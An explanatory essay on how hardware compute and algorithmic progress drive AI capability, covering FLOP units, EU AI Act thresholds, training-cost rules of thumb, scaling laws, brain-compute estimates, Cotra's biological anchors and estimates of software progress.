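# Hardware power and software in AI: compute thresholds, algorithmic progress and copied models

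## Machine, algorithm and trained program

Progress in artificial intelligence depends on more powerful machines and on better methods of using them, and forecasters have long disagreed about which matters more. If methods matter more, someone with a good idea and a modest computer could one day match an organisation with a warehouse full of chips; otherwise, the organisation stays ahead.

OpenAI's 2018 *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which measured the computing used to train well-known AI systems, attributed progress in AI to algorithms, data and the computing available for training. OpenAI measured computing because it is much easier to count than the other two. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, groups algorithms and data together as software, and reports evidence on both sides of the dispute over hardware and software. The computing needed to reach a fixed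 level of ability seems to fall several-fold each year, which supports the case for software. But some of the improvements behind that fall may bring their full benefit only on large machines.

Two ambiguous terms confuse the argument. "Flops" can mean an amount of computation or its speed, and "the program" can mean a finished model or the method for making one.

### Work and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers such as 3.14. The EU's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it slightly more broadly as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". A count of FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a machine's speed.

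A petaflop/s is a speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the peak of one modern AI chip. A petaflop/s-day is the amount of computation a machine performs at that speed in one day, or 10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. OpenAI rounded this to 10^20 and compared the unit to the kilowatt-hour, which is also a rate multiplied by a time.

Using "flops" for both a speed and an amount of computation invites mistakes, even among specialists. In the appendix to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI estimates the training of AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, by multiplying two graphics cards of 1.58 × 10^-3 "PF" each by five and a half days and a utilisation of one third. The result is 500 "PF", where PF now means an amount instead of a speed. Anyone who follows the arithmetic can correct this, but a reader of the law has less chance of correcting a similar mistake. One copy of artificialintelligenceact.eu's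 *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) gives the EU's criterion for a general-purpose model as training with more than 10^23 "floating point operations per second"; another copy of the same overview correctly omits "per second". Read literally, the faulty wording describes a machine a hundred million times as fast as a petaflop/s machine. The criterion actually concerns an amount of work, which one petaflop/s machine running at full speed would complete in a little over three years.

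The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that have to apply the AI Act, calculates the amount of work chips do by multiplying their number, the seconds they run, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of the peak they reach in practice. In one of its examples, an image generator took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 0.3 petaflop/s. At 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The utilisation figure is usually a guess. OpenAI assumed 33% for its graphics cards, and Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, assumed 40%. At these rates, a machine's rated speed is two to three times the speed it delivers.

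### Recipe and product

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, are more or less random at the start of training. Training feeds the model text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been better. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops training and keeps the weights.

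"Software" can refer to anything in this process that is not a chip. This includes the learning algorithm, the data and the training recipe, which is the code, data choices, settings and know-how needed to produce a model. It also includes the resulting weights and the code that runs them.

So "the program" may mean the training recipe or the trained model it produces. The difference matters much more here than with ordinary software, because training uses most of the computing, whereas turning source code into a running program takes little. Someone who has the weights and the code that runs them can use the model without knowing how its developer trained it, while someone who has only the recipe must do the training before they have anything that works.

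According to the European Commission, developers of open-source models qualify for certain exemptions from EU rules only if they publish the model's parameters, information on its architecture (how the parameters fit together) and information on its use. That is enough to run and modify the trained model, but the requirements do not include the code or settings used to train it.

### What training and running cost

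Training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to produce a model. Under *Recital 111* of the AI Act, it includes the long first run over a large body of text (pre-training), the generation of artificial training text, and later rounds of more specialised training (fine-tuning). Inference compute is the FLOP used to run the finished model.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is the source of two rules of thumb for estimating the computation needed to run and train a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP per token. Training needs this forward pass too, followed by a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computation.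 Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, or about 6ND FLOP for D tokens.

The European Commission works through a small case, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train.

Running the same model takes 2 × 3.8 × 10^9 = 7.6 × 10^9 FLOP per token, or 7.6 × 10^12 FLOP for a thousand-token answer. Training the model took about ten billion times as much compute as generating that answer.

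Dividing 6ND by 2N leaves 3D. Training a model therefore takes as much compute as running it on three times as many tokens as it was trained on, or about ten trillion tokens in the Commission's example. A company with millions of users may process that many, though no single user will. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, note that inference compute over a model's whole life often greatly exceeds training compute. They also point out that the number of tokens per answer is a choice. A model can reason at length before it replies, or make several attempts and keep the best. For most language tasks, they expected that 10 to 100 times more compute per answer could substitute for roughly ten times more training compute.

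The rules leave out the work a transformer does to compare each token with the others in its context (the text it has in view), which grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues ignored this work because it is small when the model's width, the number of values it uses internally to represent one token, is well above a twelfth of the context length. That condition held easily for their contexts of 1,024 tokens, but it can fail for very long ones. By their formula, a model with a width of 16,384 does as much of this work as of the work the rules count once its context reaches about 197,000 tokens. The Commission repeats the condition in a footnote but uses the number of parameters instead of the width, and practically every model meets that version.

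Some models use only a fraction of their parameters to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. Total parameters are all the numbers in the model, while active parameters are those used to process any one token. In a dense model the two are equal. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, and its developer trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

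For such a model, N in both rules has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 then needs about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP per token to run, and its pre-training took about 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of parameters instead gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is eighteen times too much and would put the model above the 10^25 threshold beyond which the EU presumes a model to be among the most capable. The machine still has to store all 671 billion parameters in memory.

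Figures published by DeepSeek's engineers provide a check on the 6N rule. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training takes 250 billion FLOP per token for DeepSeek-V3 and 2,448 billion for a dense model with 405 billion parameters. (The paper labels these figures "GFLOPS", a unit of speed, but they are plainly counts of operations.) The 6N rule gives 222 billion and 2,430 billion. For an older DeepSeek model in the same comparison, the rule's estimate is nearly a fifth too low. The rule is accurate enough for comparing quantities that differ by factors of ten or a thousand.

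### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how a model's loss falls as training compute increases. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token.

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly along a power law, across many orders of magnitude, and that the returns diminish steeply. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. With compute as the limit and everything else well chosen, the exponent is about 0.05, which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by some 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, if the law held that far. It probably does not. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a different equation:

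loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the training runs. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as the training text grows. E stays fixed and represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no model could eliminate, so the loss cannot fall below E.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from their fits that somebody with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, which works out at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. They traced the disagreement partly to the schedule by which the adjustments to the weights get smaller during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, and so underestimated what a shorter run with its own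 schedule could achieve. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also points to a difference in how parameters were counted, because Kaplan and colleagues left out those that encode vocabulary and word position.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as an earlier one, Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also needs only a quarter of the computing to run. These gains came from a better choice of model size and amount of training data, without any additional hardware, which makes Chinchilla one of the clearest examples of software progress in the field. However, it did worse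 than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, so a lower loss does not guarantee an improvement on any particular task.

The law's precision is less certain. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported. Developers also no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how developers deliberately train small models far past it to make them cheap to run. One of the European Commission's examples is an extreme case, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter.

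DeepSeek-V3 attracted wide attention in 2025 for its low reported cost, but its reported training compute roughly fits these regularities. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied simple scaling formulas to the model's published dimensions and predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours of training, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek had reported.

The rules also imply that the compute needed to run a model rises much more slowly than the compute needed to train it. If parameters and training tokens grow in proportion, training compute rises with the square of the model's size, while the compute used per token when running it rises only in proportion to size. A model that took a hundred times as much compute to train takes about ten times as much per token to run.

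### Three questions about hardware

"How much hardware does this AI need?" is therefore three questions, and the answers can lie very far apart.

What does it take to run the model? About 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and enough memory for all the parameters.

Training the model takes somebody who already has the recipe about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. This is as much computation as running the model over three times its training text. Later rounds of training add to the total.

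No formula gives the amount of computing needed to discover how to train a model. Hoffmann and colleagues used more than 400 training runs to find the ratio behind Chinchilla, most of them far smaller than Chinchilla itself. Some discoveries have needed very little computing. OpenAI estimated that the published result in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about two hours on a machine that sustains one petaflop/s. Earlier attempts would add to that total. Official figures for training compute don't show how much computing discovery takes either, because the European Commission lets developers leave out exploratory research and failed experiments with artificial data.

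## What petaflop-scale hardware can and cannot do

Long before anyone tried to count training compute, forecasters estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain. Their estimates clustered around 10^15 operations per second, give or take a factor of a hundred. One petaflop/s is 10^15 FLOP/s, so that speed came to look like a threshold for AI. It seemed that researchers with such a machine would lack only the software.

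### Measuring the brain as a computer

The roboticist Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood what the retina does, and robot-vision programs already did something similar. By his account, the retina checks about a million points for edges and movement ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

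Moravec tested this figure against Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialised chips did the work of a general computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. The test is weak because no independent evidence supports that fraction.

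The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted connections instead. He took 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), 100 signals per second at each synapse and 5 bits of information per signal:

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17,

which he rounded to 10^17 operations per second. He thought that the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and so duplicate one another's work. The thousandfold gap between his figure and Moravec's depends on whether a program has to simulate every neuron, or can replace a thousand of them with something simpler that does the same job.

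The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave an estimate between these two, telling Computerworld that 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to emulate every region of the brain.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and compared four methods of estimating the answer. The "mechanistic" method adds up the computing needed to model the brain's workings in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The "functional" method scales up from a part of the brain whose function software can already approximate, as Moravec had done. The "limit" method uses physics to set an upper bound, since erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain has a limited amount to use. The "communication" method, which Carlsmith discussed only briefly, bases its estimate on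 how much information moves around the brain.

Carlsmith gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which suggested that somewhere between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s would be enough to match the human brain's performance. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These probabilities are his personal judgments. He is a philosopher by training, and he stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. The figures also estimate how much computing power would be enough, not the minimum, so a program more efficient than the brain's might need less.

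### The hardware arrives

On 26 May 2008, an IBM supercomputer called Roadrunner at Los Alamos National Laboratory sustained 1.026 petaflop/s, or 74.5% of its theoretical peak, according to *Roadrunner Supercomputer Breaks the Petaflop Barrier*. TOP500's *June 2008* edition of the standard supercomputer ranking listed it as the first machine to reach that speed.

The hardware forecasts had been good. Bostrom had expected a supercomputer to reach 10^14 operations per second between 2004 and 2008, and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. Roadrunner beat the lower figure by a factor of ten, and Carlsmith credits Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, with about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. Moravec had predicted brain-scale hardware in cheap machines in the 2020s. A single Nvidia H100 chip peaks at about one petaflop/s. Roadrunner's speed was for 64-bit arithmetic and the H100's is for 16-bit, so the chip does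 less work per operation, but neural networks tolerate the lower precision well.

Yet Roadrunner did not lead to human-level AI. Nobody in 2008 had a program that would have made it think like a person, and the machine was far too slow to create one with the methods developers later used for large language models.

### Running a mind and producing one

An estimate of the brain's computing power gives the speed of a machine that already has the right program. An adult brain has spent decades learning, and it began with a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. The estimate leaves out both processes, which are the counterpart of training an artificial network. That training takes far more computation than producing any single answer.

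Early forecasters saw part of this. Moravec expected manufacturers to train programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, then copy the results into many robots. But the date he forecast was when the robot's own computer would become cheap. Bostrom wrote that superintelligence would need software as well as hardware. He also noted that training time rose dramatically with network size under backpropagation, the method developers still use to work out how each weight should change. He hoped a more brain-like learning rule would scale better, but did not estimate how much computation training would require.

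Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to supply that figure. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI describes the approach as treating compute as a key bottleneck, so that a forecaster can ask when developers will be able to afford enough of it. In the version to which Cotra gave most weight, the calculation is:

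training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it does what a person does in one second. She set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for the cruder design of artificial networks.
- P is the number of parameters. Existing networks suggested anything from 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, which puts P between 10^13 and 10^17. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14.
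- K × P^α is the number of data points a model of that size needs, with K and α taken from evidence on how data requirements grow.
- H is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much subjective time has to pass before the model gets a useful signal about whether it did well.

The horizon was Cotra's largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts text gets a signal at every token. She thought that models with short horizons could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid human work, with customer service and routine coding among her examples. But a transformative model might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting years, and practising those abilities could take years per data point. She considered horizons from one second to several years plausible. Her median estimate of training compute therefore ranged from about 10^31 FLOP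 for short horizons to about 10^38 FLOP for long ones.

A petaflop/s machine would need about 300 million years to reach even the low figure. At 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, that much computation amounts to about 30 million years of experience. A brain running at Carlsmith's central speed performs only about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years. Cotra considered anchoring her estimate on the computation in a human lifetime, on the genome, and on evolution, but gave each of these less weight.

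Cotra's forecast put transformative AI in the 2050s, which now looks late to many forecasters. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander traces most of the error to her assumption that better algorithms would make each unit of compute about 30% more productive every year. Later data suggested about 200%. Combined with growth in compute itself, the higher rate implies a 10.7-fold gain each year, compared with 3.6-fold in her forecast. With the newer numbers, a 2023 successor to her model gives a date of about 2030.

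Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had a more fundamental objection. He distrusted the anchors themselves and expected a new kind of method to make the whole calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such method had appeared by early 2026. That is fair, but it does not validate the anchors. Nobody has built the system whose training requirement Cotra was estimating, and matching current opinion after the model's inputs have been corrected is not a test of the model. Alexander concedes that its success may have been luck. He also considers the choice of horizon minor, which seems too generous, because the seven orders of magnitude between Cotra's short and long horizons would take about seven years to cover at a 10.7-fold annual gain and nearly thirteen at a 3.6-fold one.

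### What one petaflop/s can train

Training runs that have already happened give firmer numbers. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4, the model it released in March 2023, but a common outside estimate is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A machine that ran at a full petaflop/s without pause would need

(2 × 10^25) / 10^15 = 2 × 10^10 seconds, or about 634 years.

Later training runs were larger. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts growth in the training compute of the largest language models at four to five times a year, though data on closed models after early 2025 is limited. Two years of growth at that rate from GPT-4 would give 3 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is an extrapolation, and the true figure for any particular model could be well outside that range. The same machine would need about 15,800 years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

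Developers get around this limit by using many chips at once. Ten thousand accelerators of one petaflop/s each, at 40% utilisation, deliver 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and complete 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | One petaflop/s machine at full use | 10,000 accelerators at 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 5 × 10^17 | 8 minutes | under a second |
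| GPT-3, 2020 | about 10^23 | 3 years | 7 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 105 years | 10 days |
| GPT-4, 2023 (outside estimate) | 2 × 10^25 | 634 years | 58 days |
| Extrapolated large run, early 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 15,800 years | 4 years |

A machine running at one petaflop/s is a serious research tool. It would have trained the best image classifier of 2012 in minutes, and it could reproduce a language model of GPT-3's scale within a researcher's career. It is far too slow to train a leading model with the methods that developers used.

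Running the hardware for longer does not help much either, because methods improve in the meantime, and a long enough run will finish after one that starts later with better methods. Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds every year, as the figures in Astral Codex Ten imply. Somebody who waits a year before starting the four-year run in the last row will then need only 16 months on the same chips, and will finish 20 months sooner than somebody who starts today.

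### What a speed rating leaves out

The arithmetic so far has considered only a computer's speed, which Carlsmith warned against. His estimates assume that memory and communication are plentiful, and he reported that arithmetic speed is often not the bottleneck in AI or brain modelling. For instance, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all its synapses. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

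Memory has fallen far behind processing speed. Moravec observed that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and assumed this ratio would hold. By that rule, a petaflop/s chip would have a petabyte of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, less than a ten-thousandth as much. It is fast enough to run DeepSeek-V3, but it cannot hold the model's 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each.

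Performance also depends on bandwidth, the rate at which data moves. A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units, and an H100 can do roughly 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. The chip therefore sits idle unless a program uses each number many times each time it is fetched. Training reuses numbers fairly well because it applies the same weights to many tokens at once.

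Training also depends on the interconnect, the network that joins the chips. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (Lockwood, 2026) describes the usual method, in which developers train many copies of the model, each on its own share of the text, and synchronise them after every step. A model with 70 billion parameters has 70 billion adjustments to share each time, or 140 gigabytes at two bytes per adjustment. Sending that over an office connection of one gigabit per second would take nearly twenty minutes, and a long run has many thousands of steps. Ten thousand accelerators in ten thousand separate offices would have the same combined speed rating as a cluster of the same number, but with this method they would spend almost all of their time waiting for data.

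This kind of waiting and chip failures are two reasons why utilisation falls well short of 100%. If a chip breaks down once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 will lose one about every four and a half hours, and a cluster of 100,000 one every 26 minutes. Because the copies work in step, one broken chip can stall the others until engineers or software replace it. Lockwood, who worked on very large training clusters at Microsoft, adds that developers usually run their biggest jobs on the newest chips, which produce errors nobody has seen before. Specialists have to watch the machine day and night for weeks. Even then, training can go wrong and leave the model beyond repair, wasting the money spent on those weeks.

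### The largest machines and how laboratories use them

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, which calls its estimates for individual laboratories tentative. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from 400,000 a year earlier. Anthropic probably had more than a million. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had 600,000 to 700,000. Google owned about five million, but about half of its AI computing went to its cloud business, and part of the rest went to other internal uses such as recommendation systems. It is therefore unclear whether Google's AI laboratory had more than OpenAI.

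No laboratory had all of this in one place. xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents, and the Amazon campus in Indiana that Anthropic uses had about 500,000. xAI aimed to expand the second Colossus site to 1.4 million. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 500,000 could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, while 10,000 chips would take the same time to complete a run a fiftieth of the size.

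Epoch AI's totals combine research, training and serving users, but a simple calculation can limit the share that goes to the largest training runs. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 would finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in eight or nine days, so ten such runs a year would take less than a quarter of its capacity. Unless final training runs have become far larger than that, most of the fleet must be doing something else, such as testing methods, training smaller models or answering users' questions. A developer therefore needs much more compute to run its business and develop its next model than it used in the final training run of a well-known one.

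### The case against one giant machine

Lockwood argues that developers no longer need ever-larger single supercomputers. His main evidence is the history of OpenAI after GPT-4. Microsoft spent heavily on a huge new machine to train GPT-4's successor. OpenAI released a very large model in February 2025 (evidently GPT-4.5, though he does not name it), charged 15 times as much per token for it as for its mainstream model, and withdrew it within months. He infers from the price that serving one request may have occupied around 120 chips. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, had already impressed users, and Lockwood believes OpenAI trained it on a smaller, older machine.

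He also found, in data from a couple of dozen production training runs, that developers now tend to train medium-sized models on medium-sized clusters for hours or days. Larger clusters still save time. A job that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000, and the developer learns much sooner if it is going to fail. He attributes the continued construction of giant sites mostly to sunk cost, since companies planned them around the time of GPT-4's success.

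Lockwood, who now works for the data-storage company VAST, describes his own picture as part fact, part extrapolation and part editorial. Some of his inferences are weakly supported. He uses prices as evidence of costs, though the two can differ, and his belief about the reasoning model's hardware rests largely on what Microsoft and OpenAI did not announce. A reasoning model also starts from an already trained language model, so its own training is only part of the total cost. He also concludes that the scaling laws failed in early 2025, whereas Astral Codex Ten judged a year later that they had mostly held. The scaling laws could have held in this episode too. If ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about a tenth, a much larger model can perform exactly as the equation predicts and still not be worth 15 times the price.

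His argument is more persuasive about how the hardware can be arranged than about how much is needed. Developers are still buying computing as fast as they can. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one Colossus site and part of the other. A laboratory can spread that much computing over many medium-sized clusters and give each one a separate experiment, model or share of the users. That makes a single giant building less important, but it does little to help someone with one petaflop/s machine.

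## How much hardware a better algorithm is worth

Algorithms and machines have no common unit, so researchers convert one into the other. They compare how much training compute an old method and a new one need to reach the same performance:

compute-equivalent gain = compute needed by the old method / compute needed by the new method

Suppose a developer needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score, then finds a method that reaches it with 2.5 × 10^23. The gain is 4. If the developer keeps spending 10^24 FLOP, it gets a model as good as the old method would have produced with 4 × 10^24. That larger figure is its effective compute:

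effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

Software progress is the rate at which gains from better algorithms accumulate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates two such gains. The Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters against training text cuts the compute needed to train large models by a factor of two to four, compared with the earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues. Switching from earlier designs to the transformer was worth as much as multiplying compute by about 7.2, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 46.

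### Dividing up the growth

Effective compute is the amount of hardware compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so it makes no sense to ask which contributes more. Halving either one halves effective compute, just as halving either the length or the width of a field halves its area.

Growth is different, because the logarithms of two multiplied factors add up. Suppose training compute grows fivefold in a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for the largest language models, while software improves threefold. Effective compute then grows 15-fold, and software's share of the growth is:

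log 3 / (log 3 + log 5) = 0.477 / (0.477 + 0.699) ≈ 41%

If software improves tenfold instead, its share is 1 / (1 + 0.699), or about 59%. The two shares are equal when software also improves fivefold. For recent years, much of the old dispute is therefore about whether software improves by more or less than about fivefold a year.

The hardware growth in this calculation comes mostly from buying more chips. If compute grew only at the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every two years, it would increase about 1.4-fold a year, which is slower than almost every estimate of software progress. The growth in the number of chips that developers use is much closer to the pace of software progress.

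The shares also don't show what drives each kind of growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) adds the two growth rates in the same way, but assumes that software progress depends on the compute researchers have for experiments. In their model, halving the growth of compute eventually halves the growth of software too. Software could therefore supply 41% of the growth and still slow down badly if developers stopped adding hardware.

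### Following the cheapest model

The more direct way to measure software progress is to track the least compute anyone has needed to reach a chosen score. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in 2020. According to Epoch AI, they re-implemented 15 published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. The requirement therefore halved about every 16 months, a gain of roughly 1.7× a year.

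The weakness of this method is that its answer depends heavily on the chosen score. An early model can reach an easy score with a little more compute, so later methods seem to add little. Early methods might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard one, which makes nearly all the progress seem to come from software. Epoch AI found that the choice of score could change the estimated rate by about a factor of ten.

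There are also very few models on each line. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. The two companies had software of different quality when they trained their models. Treating the fivefold difference as one month of progress would imply an implausible gain of 5^12, or about 240 million times, in a year.

### Fitting an equation

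The alternative is to fit one equation to many models, so that the result depends less on any single score. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, of which 231 had enough information to use. They measured performance by how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia and Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text.

They took the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the numbers of parameters N and training tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time even if N and D stay the same:

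effective N = N × e^(at), effective D = D × e^(bt)

Here t is time in years, and a and b are rates of improvement the researchers estimated from the data. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.7× a year, which later authors usually round to 3×.

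This trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies a software gain of about 22,000×, while the compute that developers used grew about a millionfold. On a logarithmic scale, software would account for about 42% of the combined gain. But the researchers never observed a gain as large as 22,000× between any two models in their data, and they warned against relying on the extrapolation.

They also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to divide up the improvement in prediction itself. A factor's Shapley value is its average contribution across every possible order of adding the factors to the equation. Scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%, depending on which models they compared.

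*Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that fitting an equation requires a lot of data and assumes a particular form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right. Compute and algorithms also improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The equation treats software progress as equally valuable at every scale, an assumption that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes.

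Whitfill (2025) raised the most damaging objection in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given time. If the laboratories with the best software also use the most compute, the equation attributes some of the gains from their software to compute. It then overestimates the effect of compute and underestimates software progress. If laboratories with good software use less compute, perhaps because a chip shortage forced them to use compute more efficiently, the equation overestimates software progress.

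Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, accepts that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, he says the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than his paper estimated. If that refers to the logarithmic rate, 3× a year becomes about 1.13×, and software's share of growth alongside a fivefold increase in compute falls from 41% to 7%. This is an extreme case, but it shows that the original confidence interval covered only errors detectable with the equation.

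### Estimates from recent models

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of compute and software on AI capability. They first put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Then they took three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. Differences within a generation should come from compute alone, so they show how much capability a given increase in compute adds. The researchers attributed to software any improvement in leading models over time that compute didn't explain.

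On their scale, software added about 0.297 points a year, and each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute added an average of 0.168 points. A year of software progress was therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. However, the compute slope comes from only 12 models. Llama 1 and Llama 2 give yearly rates of 5× and 4×, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×, because extra compute improved capability less in that family, leaving more of the improvement to be explained by software. The researchers were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Across the three families, the intervals run from 1× to 50×.

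Whitfill, Snodin and Becker used a measure closer to practical work, the time horizon calculated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families to estimate how much the horizon rises with compute, then subtracted the growth in compute from the total. They estimated software progress at 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2× to 37×. This estimate again relies on very few model families.

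Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, again followed the model trained with the least compute, this time to measure the rate of catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed to train a model with an ability that an earlier model had falls over time. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, where nobody has a more capable model to learn from. A developer that is catching up knows the goal is achievable, may know how others reached it, and can train its model on the outputs of a better one.

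Scher estimated how fast the training compute needed to reach a given score fell, using models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. At each of several score levels, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute. The median rate was 16× a year, and an average weighted by his own judgment of each level's reliability was 57×. His overall estimate, which also drew on other research, was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

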